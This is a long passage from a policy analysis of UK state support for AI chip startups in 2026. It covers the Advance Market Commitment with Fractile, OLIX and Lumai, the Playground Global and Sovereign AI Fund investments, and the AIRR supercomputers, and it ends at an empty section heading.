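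The October Budget was the first real chance to fund a factory. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) puts the Budget's support for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan said the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The largest sums in that announcement included £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and the Sovereign AI Fund received another £60 million.

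The item closest to manufacturing was the £18 million chip design academy, which made up less than 3% of the package. The University of Edinburgh says the academy will connect British research more directly with advanced manufacturing. The Budget does not appear to have included money for a commercial fab or the foundry network.

In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade presented the AMC contracts as part of reindustrialisation and said they would create 450 jobs. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai do not run commercial chip fabs, so few of those jobs are likely to be in fabrication.

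## The £150 million promise to buy new chips

On 6 December, ministers announced contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai for chips that are not yet established on the market. The government bought the chips through an Advance Market Commitment (AMC), a method economists designed to get vaccines to poor countries. AMCs have a fairly good record with vaccines, but chips are a harder case, and ministers have published very little about the terms of this AMC.

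### How an AMC works

The buyer first writes a specification of what a product must do, leaving companies free to decide how. It then promises to buy a certain quantity of products that meet the specification, or to spend a certain sum on them. The promise has to be legally binding because companies will spend years and a lot of money on development before the buyer pays them anything. When a company delivers, the buyer tests the product and pays the agreed price if it passes.

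If the product fails the test, the buyer pays nothing, and the company and its investors lose what they spent. This makes an AMC attractive to taxpayers, who bear most of the loss when a grant-funded project fails. But a startup has to pay its engineers before it receives any money from the buyer, so it must raise funds on the strength of the future payment. The promise is therefore worth most to a company whose investors already believe in the technology.

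Many buyers therefore pay part of the price in advance. Frontier, a fund that Stripe, Alphabet and other companies launched in 2022 to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air, pays young companies up front for small quantities and more mature ones only when they deliver. Every pound paid up front moves some of the risk from the company to the buyer, so an AMC paid entirely in advance with no refund would be much like a grant.

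Ministers do not appear to have published how much of the £146.8 million they will pay before delivery, or whether they can recover any of it if a chip fails. Without those terms, nobody outside the negotiations can tell who would bear the loss.

The government's model for the scheme suggests that taxpayers may carry some of the risk. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, reported that ministers based the chip promise on the way Britain bought Covid vaccines. In 2020 the government ordered from several developers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and made large, non-refundable advance payments. In 2021 it cancelled its order with the French company Valneva. Paying for some failures made sense when each week of lockdown cost billions of pounds. The argument is much weaker for a research computer, because late chips would only make it less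 useful.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Michael Kremer, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, developed the idea of AMCs with several colleagues to encourage companies to develop vaccines for poor countries. Developing a vaccine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but each extra dose is cheap to make. Once a company has spent that money, a charity or government that buys most of the doses can push the price down almost to the cost of production. Companies expect this, so they develop something else. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a binding price agreed before the company invests solves it.

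In 2007 Britain, four other countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. They wanted 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply 15% of that, or 30 million doses a year, for ten years could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

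The donors paid this money as a bonus of $3.50 a dose, on top of a basic price of no more than $3.50. The company would receive its full $225 million after about 64 million doses, or a little over two years. It then had to keep supplying the vaccine at $3.50 or less for the rest of the ten years. The bonus helped repay the cost of expanding production, and in return poor countries got a low price for most of the contract.

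Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then, companies had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The economists also compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one that had no AMC, the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the countries that the programme served, use of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average about five years faster. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the AMC may not explain the whole difference.

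The programme deserves little credit for inventing the vaccines. The first two suppliers, Pfizer and GSK, had developed theirs for rich countries, and both vaccines were approved or close to approval when the programme began. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that donors were giving too much money to two large companies. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019 and then offered its vaccine at $2 a dose.

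Kremer and his colleagues argue that when a product is nearly finished, a buyer should tie its payments to production capacity, as the pneumococcal donors did. A product that is still a long way off needs a reward large enough to pay for research that may fail. The British chips fall between the two. The companies have designs, and Lumai has a working system, but none has a record of supplying large AI computers.

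### Why chips are a harder case

Vaccines for poor countries needed an advance market commitment (AMC) because the people who would receive them could not pay. The customers for AI chips include some of the richest companies in the world, so a British chip that clearly beat Nvidia's would not need the government to find it a buyer. These companies pay well for technology they want. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology and hired its founder, in a deal that press reports valued at $20 billion.

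Chip startups lack the trust of potential customers. A cloud company takes a serious risk if it fills a data centre with chips from a supplier that may go bankrupt and whose software few people have used. The first customer bears that risk, and later customers learn from the result without taking the same risk. This is a good reason for the state to buy first, though Kremer gave a different one for vaccines.

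The government should also publish how the chips perform, because other buyers can only learn from a trial if they see the results. In June officials said that installing the chips in the AIRR would expose them to many kinds of work and bring them new users, but officials do not appear to have promised to publish measurements.

The hold-up problem exists for chips in a weaker form. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them design their own accelerators, so they can bargain hard with a startup that has already spent its money. An AMC fixes only the price of the government's own order, not the price Microsoft or Amazon will offer later.

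Competition also moves much faster in chips than in vaccines. A pneumococcal vaccine that worked in 2010 still worked in 2020, while Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year. If the cost of running the best chips on the market halved each year, a new design that cost a quarter as much to run as its rivals in December 2026 would cost about 56% as much as the best chips available in February 2028.

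This makes the specification difficult to write. The only performance test the UK government has published is that the hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware". If that means hardware on sale when the companies signed, a chip could pass the test and still be worse than what the government could buy from Nvidia at delivery. If it means hardware on sale at delivery, the companies cannot know in advance what they have to beat. Officials also did not say whether they would measure cost, energy or speed for each user.

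Finally, the British AMC is small and covers a single purchase, whereas the vaccine donors offered a market lasting ten years. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have one order between them and are not promised another, although they can compete for the £250 million of specialised chips that the government plans to buy later. Splitting the £146.8 million equally would give each company £49 million, about an eighth of the £400 million that International Business Strategies' figures imply for designing a complicated 5-nanometre chip. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in £146.8 million roughly every four hours. Kendall accepted that the original £100 million sounded small, according to Smyth and Heikkilä.

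An order of this size can help persuade an investor who is nearly convinced, and it gives engineers real users to work with, but it can't pay for the development of a leading inference chip. Its benefits are worthwhile but much smaller than those of the vaccine programme, which paid for a large part of the market it was meant to create.

### From the first pledge to the award

The promise began in a letter to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 21 November 2025. Narayan (2025) wrote in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* that the government would commit up to £100 million to high-performance AI chips for public supercomputers, once companies reached a performance benchmark. He wanted data centres in AI Growth Zones to use British chips alongside those of established suppliers.

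Narayan made the commitment "subject to due diligence" and did not include the benchmark, so companies did not yet have a binding promise, but they still liked the idea. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), published three days after the letter, called it a significant signal of intent. Lumai had reason to welcome it, since the company hoped to sell chips to the government. In March 2026, ministers described the AMC to MPs as "a deeply innovative procurement shift", according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026).

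In June the UK government raised the sum to £150 million and said it would award the money "this summer". On 29 July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might house the new supercomputer, still referred to the "upcoming" AMC and repeated that the award would come in the summer. By then, Burnham had decided to abolish DSIT. The contracts came more than two months after the end of summer, and the government has not explained the delay. The reorganisation is an obvious possible cause, but negotiating three contracts for unproven products would have been slow under any government.

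The process was also less open than the vaccine AMC, whose donors published the price and the required standard so that any manufacturer could try to meet them. The British government does not appear to have published detailed performance tests, or a tender notice on Find a Tender, the official website for large public contracts. A startup that missed out cannot easily find out how fast or how cheap its chip would have had to be. This weakens the AMC's signal to the rest of the industry, which is supposed to be one of its main benefits.

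The scheme looks more like an advance purchase from chosen suppliers than an AMC in Kremer's sense. The government chose three suppliers before they delivered, whereas a pure AMC stays open until someone meets the specification. Choosing early lets the companies show a signed contract to investors and foundries, and lets officials plan the computer around specific machines. But if a fourth company produces a better chip in 2027, almost none of the £150 million will be left for it.

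EconoTimes noted that the announcement included no split between the three companies and no delivery timetable, and that official documents contained no explanation of why the contracts came to £3.2 million less than the budget. That difference is too small to matter much, but the split matters more because a £50 million order would mean far more to Lumai than to Fractile, which had just raised over £500 million.

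The nearest thing to a delivery date is DSIT's statement in July that the AMC hardware would go live in the supercomputer's first phase, in early 2028. A foundry typically needs four or five months to turn a finished design into packaged samples. Engineers then need a couple of months to test them, and the foundry needs another four or five months to make the full batch. Someone must then build the servers, install them and get the software running. To meet that date, a company would have to tape out its chip around the start of 2027, unless it risked ordering the full batch before testing the samples. A serious design mistake could easily add six months, and the company would miss the date.

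### Whether foreign companies could bid

The government was vague about which companies it would buy from. Smyth and Heikkilä wrote in November 2025 that the promise was to buy from British companies. In June 2026 ministers said the money would go on chips from "innovative startups and British firms". RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear whether these were two groups or one, and concluded that Britain had favoured its own firms without going as far as full protectionism. In the technical notes to the June announcement, officials described the suppliers only as companies with next-generation hardware.

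Procurement law limits how far ministers can favour British suppliers. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, public bodies awarding large contracts may not discriminate against suppliers from countries that have a procurement treaty with Britain. The most important of these treaties is the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In an ordinary competition, the government could not have turned away an American company such as Cerebras for being American. It would have had more freedom to exclude a Chinese company, because China has not joined the agreement.

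At least two of the Act's exceptions could apply to the AMC. A public body can award a contract without a competition if it is buying a prototype, or new goods developed at its request, to test or develop them. A first batch of experimental servers fits that description fairly well. The WTO agreement has a similar exception, but it does not cover production in quantity to make a product commercially viable or to recover its development costs. Ministers have said they want to help companies bring their products to market, so a large order would be harder to justify on this basis.

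Ministers can also exempt a contract when national security requires it. Kendall had made sovereignty and security central to the case for British chips, and Walter Goodwin, Fractile's chief executive, said in December that the AI Security Institute would be among those to benefit from the new hardware. A court might still ask why national security required these research machines to contain British chips when most of the AIRR runs on American ones.

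A third possibility is that officials held an open competition and the British companies won it. The Act lets public bodies consider wider benefits such as jobs and training when they compare bids, as long as they treat suppliers from treaty countries equally. The contracts came with promises of jobs and apprenticeships, which would fit this explanation, but ministers have not said that such promises affected the choice.

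The government does not appear to have said which route it took, so it is unclear whether foreign companies had a real chance. More information should come out in 2027. The Act normally requires public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing it, although they can remove commercially sensitive details. If ministers signed these contracts in early December, the copies are due by early March, unless an exemption applies. The copies could also show who bears the loss if a chip fails.

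### Fractile's chip

Fractile is trying to remove the main bottleneck in decode, the time a GPU spends fetching the model's weights from external memory. Goodwin, who studied robotics at Oxford, founded the company in 2022 to build a chip that keeps the weights on the processor and does the arithmetic in or right beside the memory that holds them. This approach, called in-memory computing, saves time and energy because the data travels a much shorter distance.

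In 2024 Fractile said, based on simulations, that its design would run a large language model 100 times faster than existing hardware and at a tenth of the cost. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office described the company's approach as covering chips, software and fundamental research into machine learning, but gave no specifications. Fractile does not appear to have published measurements from a finished chip.

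Fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, which limits how much a chip can hold. Graphcore's accelerator was about as large as a single chip can be and held 0.9 gigabytes. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and would fill about 156 of these chips, and the 43-gigabyte key-value cache of one very long conversation would need 48 more. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve these figures, but many of the best models are far larger than Llama 3 70B. Newer manufacturing processes don't help much, because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

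A system like this can still be economical if it is fast enough to serve a great many users. Fractile therefore needs to show that a group of its chips can run a large modern model, with long conversations, at a lower cost per token than a rack of GPUs. Cost is a more important test than speed because Groq and Cerebras have already shown that on-chip memory makes inference very fast.

### OLIX's family of chips

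James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024, after starting a company that makes brain-monitoring technology. OLIX has disclosed even less than Fractile. Telecompaper's *AI chip start-up Olix wins equity investment from Sovereign AI fund* reports that OLIX is developing a range of chips, each designed for one part of the inference process. When the government bought a stake in OLIX in August, the Cabinet Office said only that it was rethinking the inference chip from first principles. Press reports early in the year described an "optical tensor processing unit", which would combine on-chip memory with connections that use light.

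Specialisation makes sense because prefill mainly needs arithmetic, while decode needs fast access to memory. An operator with a separate chip for each phase can buy the right number of each, but it has to guess in advance the balance between long questions and long answers.

After prefill, the system must also send the key-value cache to the chip that will write the answer. Moving a 43-gigabyte cache over a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would take 0.43 seconds, about as long as a Blackwell GPU needs to generate 30 tokens with Llama 3 70B. Systems can hide some of this delay by sending the cache in pieces while prefill is still running. Fast optical connections would also help, which may be why OLIX is interested in them.

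A range of chips is an ambitious goal for a two-year-old company because each design needs its own masks, testing and software. Nvidia is also developing specialised chips, and in September 2025 it announced a GPU designed for prefill. OLIX does not appear to have published a specification, a benchmark or a photograph of a working product, so outsiders cannot judge whether a product will be ready by early 2028, though officials and investors have presumably seen more.

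### Lumai's optical servers

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, multiplies numbers with light. This method generally represents a list of input numbers as the brightness of a row of light beams. Each beam spreads out over a grid of tiny filters, and each filter lets through a fraction of the light set by one of the model's weights. The brightness of the light that gets through represents the product of the input and the weight. Lenses gather the light from each row of filters onto a detector, which adds up the products. The device can therefore multiply a whole table of weights by a list of inputs in a single pass.

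The design saves energy because it performs many multiplications for each conversion between electrical signals and light. With a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 filters, one pass performs a million multiplications. The electronics convert only 1,000 inputs into light and 1,000 results back into electrical signals, which is one conversion for every 500 multiplications. A larger grid improves the ratio. Lumai sends its light through open space in three dimensions, which makes large grids easier to build than on the flat surface of a chip.

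The weights are a bigger problem. A grid of a million filters holds a million weights at a time, so Llama 3 70B would need 70,000 different grid settings to produce one token. If each change of settings took a millisecond, a device with one grid would need 70 seconds per token. A device could use many grids at once, change them faster, or apply each setting to thousands of tokens before moving on. The last option works well in prefill, when the whole question is already available, but badly in decode. This kind of optical processor would therefore work best next to an electronic chip that handles decode.

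Noise also limits how accurately light can be measured. Many models tolerate low precision, but Lumai still has to show that its answers are as good as a digital chip's. Electronics must also do everything except the large multiplications, including storing the key-value cache, so the whole server will speed up less than the multiplications do.

Of the three companies, Lumai has shown the public the most. Its Iris servers are deployed in the Scaling Inference Lab. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* describes the deployment as a world first. It is still a test, and Patel and Singh's judgement that optical processors are not ready for production at the largest scale also applies to Lumai. The AIRR order would be a big step up for the company, which announced a funding round of only a little over $10 million in 2025.

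Choosing three different designs makes it more likely that at least one will work. If each had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. But they could fail for the same reasons. All three depend on future models spending most of their time on the same kind of arithmetic as today's, and on researchers adopting unfamiliar software. AIRR users already have free access to Nvidia GPUs, which run almost every published model without changes. If adapting a model to a new chip takes a month, most users will stay with Nvidia, however fast the new chip is.

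### The 450 jobs

Ministers said the contracts would create more than 450 jobs. That is about £326,000 of contract value per job, but the money also buys computers, so the figure isn't a cost per job in the usual sense.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) quotes Reynolds as promising the jobs "as well as" graduate schemes, apprenticeships and T-level placements. EconoTimes reported that the job total included these training places, but Reynolds's wording suggests they are extra. The department did not say when the jobs would exist, how long they would last or how many each company would create.

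The contracts alone could not support 450 engineers for long. If each engineer cost an employer £100,000 a year, including tax and pension contributions, the total would be £45 million a year. The whole £146.8 million would last just over three years, with nothing left to pay foundries, memory suppliers and server manufacturers, most of them abroad. Private investors will therefore have to pay for many of these jobs.

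Some of the jobs would probably have existed without the AMC. Fractile and OLIX had both raised large sums before the contracts were announced, and Fractile was already planning to expand in Bristol. The government would need to compare the companies' hiring plans from before and after the award to show what the AMC added, but it does not appear to have published those plans. Even if the contracts created all 450 jobs, employment in the British semiconductor industry would rise by less than 3%.

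## Investment in chip startups

Private investors are paying for most of the engineers at Fractile and OLIX, and the government wants the public to own a share of companies like these. The AI Hardware Plan creates one new fund for this, a venture fund managed by Playground Global. The state's other investments in chip companies come from the Sovereign AI Fund and directly from the British Business Bank, and don't count towards the £1.1 billion.

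### The Playground fund

Playground Global is a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California, that manages more than $1.7 billion and specialises in hardware. Its partners include Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel. In June, the British Business Bank said in *Silicon Valley deeptech VC Playground Global to launch in the UK* that it was working towards a commitment of up to £150 million to Playground, which would be its largest. The Bank's largest commitment had been $100 million to a life sciences fund, according to ICAEW's *A busier business bank*, until it committed £100 million to a healthcare fund.

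Ministers presented the fund as money for AI hardware companies, as did *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure* (Nugent, 2026). The Bank describes it more broadly, saying it will invest in "deeptech" companies (those that build products on new science or engineering), with a particular focus on hardware. A company that makes quantum computers or robots could qualify, so AI chip designers may receive much less than £150 million.

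In June the Bank still had to finish its due diligence (checking the manager's record, finances and team) and negotiate the terms. These normally cover the manager's fees, the companies the fund may back and what happens if an important partner leaves. The exact amount was therefore not settled, and the Bank could have withdrawn.

A large early commitment like this is called a cornerstone. According to BusinessCloud, the Bank's cornerstones enable funds to reach a first close, when enough investors have committed for the manager to start investing while seeking more. Neither the Bank nor Playground appears to have announced a first close, a target size or an investment by early December, six months after the launch.

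The Bank did complete a similar deal in September, putting £75 million into a fund that Molten Ventures, a London-listed investor, runs for later-stage technology companies. Business Quarter's *Molten reaches £175m close with state backing* (2026) reports that Molten added £100 million and was aiming for £350 million in total. If the Bank's £150 million made up the same share of Playground's fund, that fund would have £350 million at first close and £700 million at full size. But Molten and the Bank supplied all the money in Molten's first close, so even that deal had yet to attract outside investors.

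### How the Bank would make money

In most venture funds, an investor like the Bank is a limited partner, which supplies money while the manager chooses the companies. The Bank would pay its £150 million in instalments as Playground found companies to back, and would receive its share of the proceeds when Playground sold its stakes in them. Managers typically charge about 2% of the committed money each year and keep 20% of the profit.

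At those rates, fees would take £30 million over ten years and leave £120 million to invest. If Playground tripled that to £360 million, the Bank would first get back its £150 million, and Playground would keep £42 million of the £210 million profit. The Bank would finish with £318 million, a little over twice what it put in. Fees often fall in a fund's later years, which would improve the result slightly, but the terms for this fund are not public.

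The Bank's record includes one very large success. Public money went into an Oxford venture fund in 2008, and the fund became an early investor in OrganOx, which makes machines that keep donated livers alive outside the body. The Japanese company Terumo bought OrganOx in 2025 for more than $1.5 billion. According to ITPro's *British Business Bank commits £50m to deep tech fund*, investors including the Bank made 19.2 times their money.

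Few investments do nearly as well, and this one took many years to pay off. The return came from a foreign company buying a British one, which ministers want to happen less often in AI hardware. A fund manager has to sell its stakes eventually, and the highest bidder for a successful chip startup will often be American.

### The argument over an American manager

Britain has few investors with experience of taking a processor from prototype to mass production. Leandros Kalisperas, the Bank's chief investment officer, said Playground's expertise was scarce across Europe too. Gelsinger knows potential suppliers and customers who might not respond to a young British company. The Bank also expects Playground to open an office in Britain, its first outside the United States, and other investors there could learn from it.

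Playground had already invested in Britain, leading a £13 million funding round for Phasecraft, a British company that writes software for quantum computers (University of Bristol, *Phasecraft announces £13m Series A funding round to reach practical quantum advantage*). But it also backed PsiQuantum, whose founders left British universities to build a quantum computer in California. An investor with good American contacts can help a company move to the US as easily as it can help it sell chips there.

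Playground also has a competing interest. It owns part of d-Matrix, an American company that, like Fractile, designs inference chips around in-memory computing. A British startup with a similar product might hesitate to show Playground its plans, and Playground might not want to finance a rival to d-Matrix. Gelsinger has personally invested in Fractile.

Gelsinger has also openly supported American industrial policy. In July 2025 he called for a US sovereign wealth fund to preserve America's technological lead, according to OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025). The Trump administration later announced plans to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup he chairs that develops lasers for chipmaking. Working with both governments is not improper, but British ministers cannot assume that he will put their aims first.

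The Bank can deal with much of this in the contract, where it could require Playground to spend a minimum share of the fund on companies based in Britain and to give its British team real power over investments. Otherwise, the Bank might only be helping an American firm find British companies for American buyers. With those terms, an experienced American manager would probably be better for chip startups than a British one that knew little about hardware.

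### The Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in companies directly, so the state takes the risk of choosing them. The fund offers between £1 million and £10 million on the same terms as private investors. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reports that the fund usually invests £5 million to £10 million in a company's first substantial funding rounds. The original £500 million would pay for 50 investments of £10 million each.

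Companies can also get up to a million hours of GPU time on public supercomputers, equivalent to using all 5,448 GPUs of Isambard-AI in Bristol for nearly eight days. This is generous for a company that trains models, but less useful to chip designers, who mostly need design software and prototypes. They can still use the time to adapt models to their hardware.

In return for computing time, the fund can ask for a right of first refusal, which lets it invest when the company next raises money. The fund also offers faster visas for foreign staff, which may help a chip designer more than computing time because experienced engineers are hard to find in Britain. It offers research awards and contracts of up to £10 million, and it will pay the legal costs of an overseas startup that wants to become a British company, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers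 Smith.

Its first investment, in April 2026, was an undisclosed sum in Callosum. Callosum doesn't make chips, but its software could help British chip designers by letting data centres add a few of their accelerators without replacing existing Nvidia GPUs. The UK government says Callosum's approach suits the mixed system it plans for the new AIRR supercomputer.

James Wise, chair of the Sovereign AI Fund, boasted at the launch of meeting a company's founders on a Monday, doing due diligence on the Tuesday and deciding on the Wednesday. The Bank, by contrast, has gone six months without an announcement on Playground, though it has much more at stake there. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reported that the fund had invested in three startups by 23 July, all for undisclosed sums. OLIX became the fifth about a week later. Six others had received computing time or other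 support without selling shares to the fund.

### The money behind OLIX and Fractile

Private investors had valued both companies at around $1 billion or more before the state bought any shares in them.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Public investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIX | early in the year | $220m | over $1bn | none |
| Fractile | May | $220m | about $1bn | none |
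| OLIX | August | at least $100m | over $1bn | Sovereign AI Fund |
| Fractile | November | $720m | $7bn | Sovereign AI Fund and British Business Bank |

The Cabinet Office described OLIX's August round only as "nine-figure", so it was worth at least $100 million. At the exchange rate used in *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026), the four rounds total at least £944 million. Two companies therefore raised an amount in one year equal to more than four-fifths of the AI Hardware Plan's £1.1 billion.

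The government did not disclose how much either public investor contributed to the round, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). A few days before the announcement, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* relayed a Telegraph report that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". Even £200 million would be 20 times the fund's stated maximum for one company and two-fifths of its original budget, so the report is hard to believe without confirmation.

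The British Business Bank can invest more than the Sovereign AI Fund. TechInformed's *British Business Bank pledges £6.6bn for startups* gives the Bank's limit for direct investments as £60 million per company, but the Bank committed £100 million to Oxford Quantum Circuits in June 2026. If the Bank had invested £100 million in Fractile, and the fund had invested £10 million in each company, private investors would still have provided about 87% of the £944 million.

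Fractile's valuation rose quickly. City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI* reports that Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund led the May round. In August, after agreeing to supply Anthropic, the company was in talks to raise money at a $6.5 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*). Fractile had a leading AI developer as a customer months before it won a government contract, which weakens the case that it needed the state to be its first customer.

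Fractile has not shipped a commercial product, and investors based its high valuation on prototypes and the company's technical approach, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026). The valuation therefore does not prove that the chip works. Fractile plans to ship its first chips and systems in 2027, with larger volumes in the second half of the year.

The state also paid much more for its shares by waiting until November, when £10 million bought about 0.2% of Fractile. The same amount would have bought about 1.3% in May, and that stake would have been worth just over £60 million on paper by November, even after the company issued new shares. Fractile might not have wanted the fund's money in May, but a gain like this would help an early-stage fund cover its losses on failed investments.

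### What public money adds

Fractile raised £539 million from investors including BlackRock and Google's venture arm, CapitalG, so the public money in the round may have replaced private money. The Cabinet Office said the Bank's support would help Fractile get the long-term capital it needs, but did not say the round would have been smaller without that support. The Sovereign AI Fund's published limits imply that it contributed no more than 2% of the round.

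Taxpayers at least share in any profit. Travers Smith traces the idea to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that a state that takes early risks on companies should own part of those that succeed. The argument is persuasive for grants and prototypes, which the state funds before private investors are willing to take the risk. It is much weaker for a company such as Fractile, which is already worth $7 billion. For a £10 million stake to grow tenfold, Fractile would have to be worth at least $70 billion.

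The British Business Bank gives a different reason, that Britain has too little domestic money for growing companies. It told MPs in *Written evidence (ACT0027)* that pension funds provide 10% of British venture capital, compared with 72% in the United States. The four firms that led Fractile's November round are all American. If Fractile succeeds, most of the financial gain will go abroad, even if all its engineers stay in Bristol and London.

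The British Business Bank says it has invested over £600 million directly in more than 50 companies, an average of about £12 million each. Public stakes this small make little difference. Persuading British pension funds to invest would do more, and the government says it wants to do this, but the plan sets no target for AI hardware.

Public investors can add more by backing companies that others overlook. The British Business Bank's *AI dominates UK smaller business equity market with record investment share* reports that AI companies received a record 44% of equity investment in smaller British businesses in 2025, but the ten largest deals in the whole market took nearly a quarter of the money. A startup developing optical networks or a new type of memory may find it much harder than Fractile to raise £10 million. That sum would also buy a larger share of such a startup than of Fractile,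 and some influence over it.

Callosum was a young company when the Sovereign AI Fund invested, but OLIX and Fractile were already among the best-funded chip startups in Europe. In July the fund also joined a $450 million round for CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to design materials (Sovereign AI, 2026). Joining large rounds attracts attention and places the fund alongside respected investors, but its money probably makes the least difference in them.

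Travers Smith doubts that the fund can solve the shortage of growth capital and compares it with the EU's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which will invest €100 million or more at a time. Wise responds that a small sum can change a young company's course, and that the fund will introduce founders to larger investors, including the Bank. This argument applies to Callosum, but not to a company that already has Founders Fund and Accel as shareholders.

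### Whether the companies have to stay

According to Travers Smith, the Sovereign AI Fund uses incentives, not requirements, to keep companies in Britain. The Cabinet Office says every company the fund backs is "firmly anchored" in the country, but a company can meet that description through its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff. A company could therefore move its headquarters abroad and still qualify if most of its engineers worked in Britain.

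A right of first refusal lets the fund buy more shares but not block a sale, so it doesn't keep a company in Britain. With about 0.2% of Fractile, the fund would have almost no say in a shareholder vote. By contrast, the US government bought 10% of Intel in 2025, and OMFIF expects it to become xLight's largest shareholder.

Ministers could ask for a special share, which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions. The state has one in Rolls-Royce that restricts foreign control. But investors pay less for a startup they cannot freely sell, and Fractile had plenty of other offers. The government has more bargaining power with a young company that needs its money, although restrictions at that stage might put off the private investors the company will need later.

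The state's main power to stop a sale comes from takeover law, which ministers can use whether or not the state owns shares in the company. Buyers must notify the government before they take control of companies in certain sensitive sectors, including computing hardware. Ministers allowed the sales of Graphcore and Alphawave, so whether Fractile stays British will depend more on their willingness to use this power than on the fund.

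### Investor and customer at once

The government bought stakes in OLIX in August and Fractile on 11 November, then awarded both companies chip contracts on 6 December. It intended to be both investor and customer, and said in the plan that the Sovereign AI Fund would work with the Scaling Inference Lab to test technologies and prepare them for use in the AIRR. Travers Smith lists government orders among the benefits of taking the fund's money.

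There is a reasonable case for the state buying from startups in which it owns shares. A public order can make a startup more valuable, and taxpayers then recover some of that value through the state's shares. Officials who have examined a company as investors should also know more about its chances of delivering. Lumai won a contract without any announced investment from the fund, so selling shares to the state does not seem to have been a condition.

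Officials may become reluctant to admit that a company they backed has failed, more because of embarrassment than money. If a contract added £500 million to Fractile's value, a £10 million stake would gain less than £1 million, which is too little to influence them much. But the same two departments announced both the Fractile investment and the chip contracts, so rejecting Fractile's chips would make both decisions look bad. Publishing the chips' test results would reduce this risk.

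Wise, the fund's chair, is also a partner at Balderton, a London venture capital firm that invested in Fractile in the same round as the fund. Such overlaps are common when governments recruit working investors, and the usual remedy is for the person concerned to stay out of the decision. The government does not appear to have said whether Wise did so.

### Export finance and licences

A chip company with a large foreign order may have to pay its foundry months before the customer pays. UK Export Finance can guarantee part of a bank loan to cover the gap, which makes the bank more willing to lend. The government says it is also looking at ways to finance installing British hardware in data centres, so that companies have a working example to show foreign buyers.

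Some advanced chips and the technology behind them need an export licence because they could have military uses. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles applications, will advise startups on whether they need a licence and help them apply. This support costs the government little and will matter more once companies have products to export, which for Fractile will be 2027 at the earliest.

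## The £750 million supercomputer

The government has ordered chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai for a supercomputer that has no site yet. It will join three existing machines in the AIRR and be the first to combine several kinds of AI chip. At most £400 million of its £750 million budget could go to British chip firms, and they will probably receive much less.

### The three existing machines

The AIRR gives researchers, smaller companies and public bodies free computing time. Each of its machines uses AI chips from a different American company.

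| Machine | Host | AI chips | Server supplier | World rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 from Nvidia | HPE | 15th (November) |
| Dawn | University of Cambridge | 1,024 from Intel | Dell | 117th (November) |
| Zenith | University of Cambridge | about 576 from AMD | Dell | 68th (June) |

The chip counts for Isambard-AI and Dawn come from the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Zenith's count is an estimate. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* gives eight GPUs per node, or server. The number of processor cores listed by TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is consistent with 72 nodes.

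Isambard-AI is by far the largest of the three. TweakTown's *NVIDIA unveils UKs fastest and one of the worlds most efficient supercomputers* reports Nvidia's figure of 21 exaFLOPS for its AI performance. That figure is for low-precision arithmetic, on numbers with two or three significant digits, which is good enough for most AI. TOP500 tests machines on numbers with about 16 digits, which simulations often need, and on that test Isambard-AI reaches about 0.22 exaFLOPS.

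Zenith cost £36 million and took its first users in August. The University of Cambridge calls it the UK's largest AI-for-science platform designed for both simulation and AI. Isambard-AI has more than nine times as many AI chips as Zenith, so the claim can hold only among platforms designed for both uses.

### Who uses the AIRR

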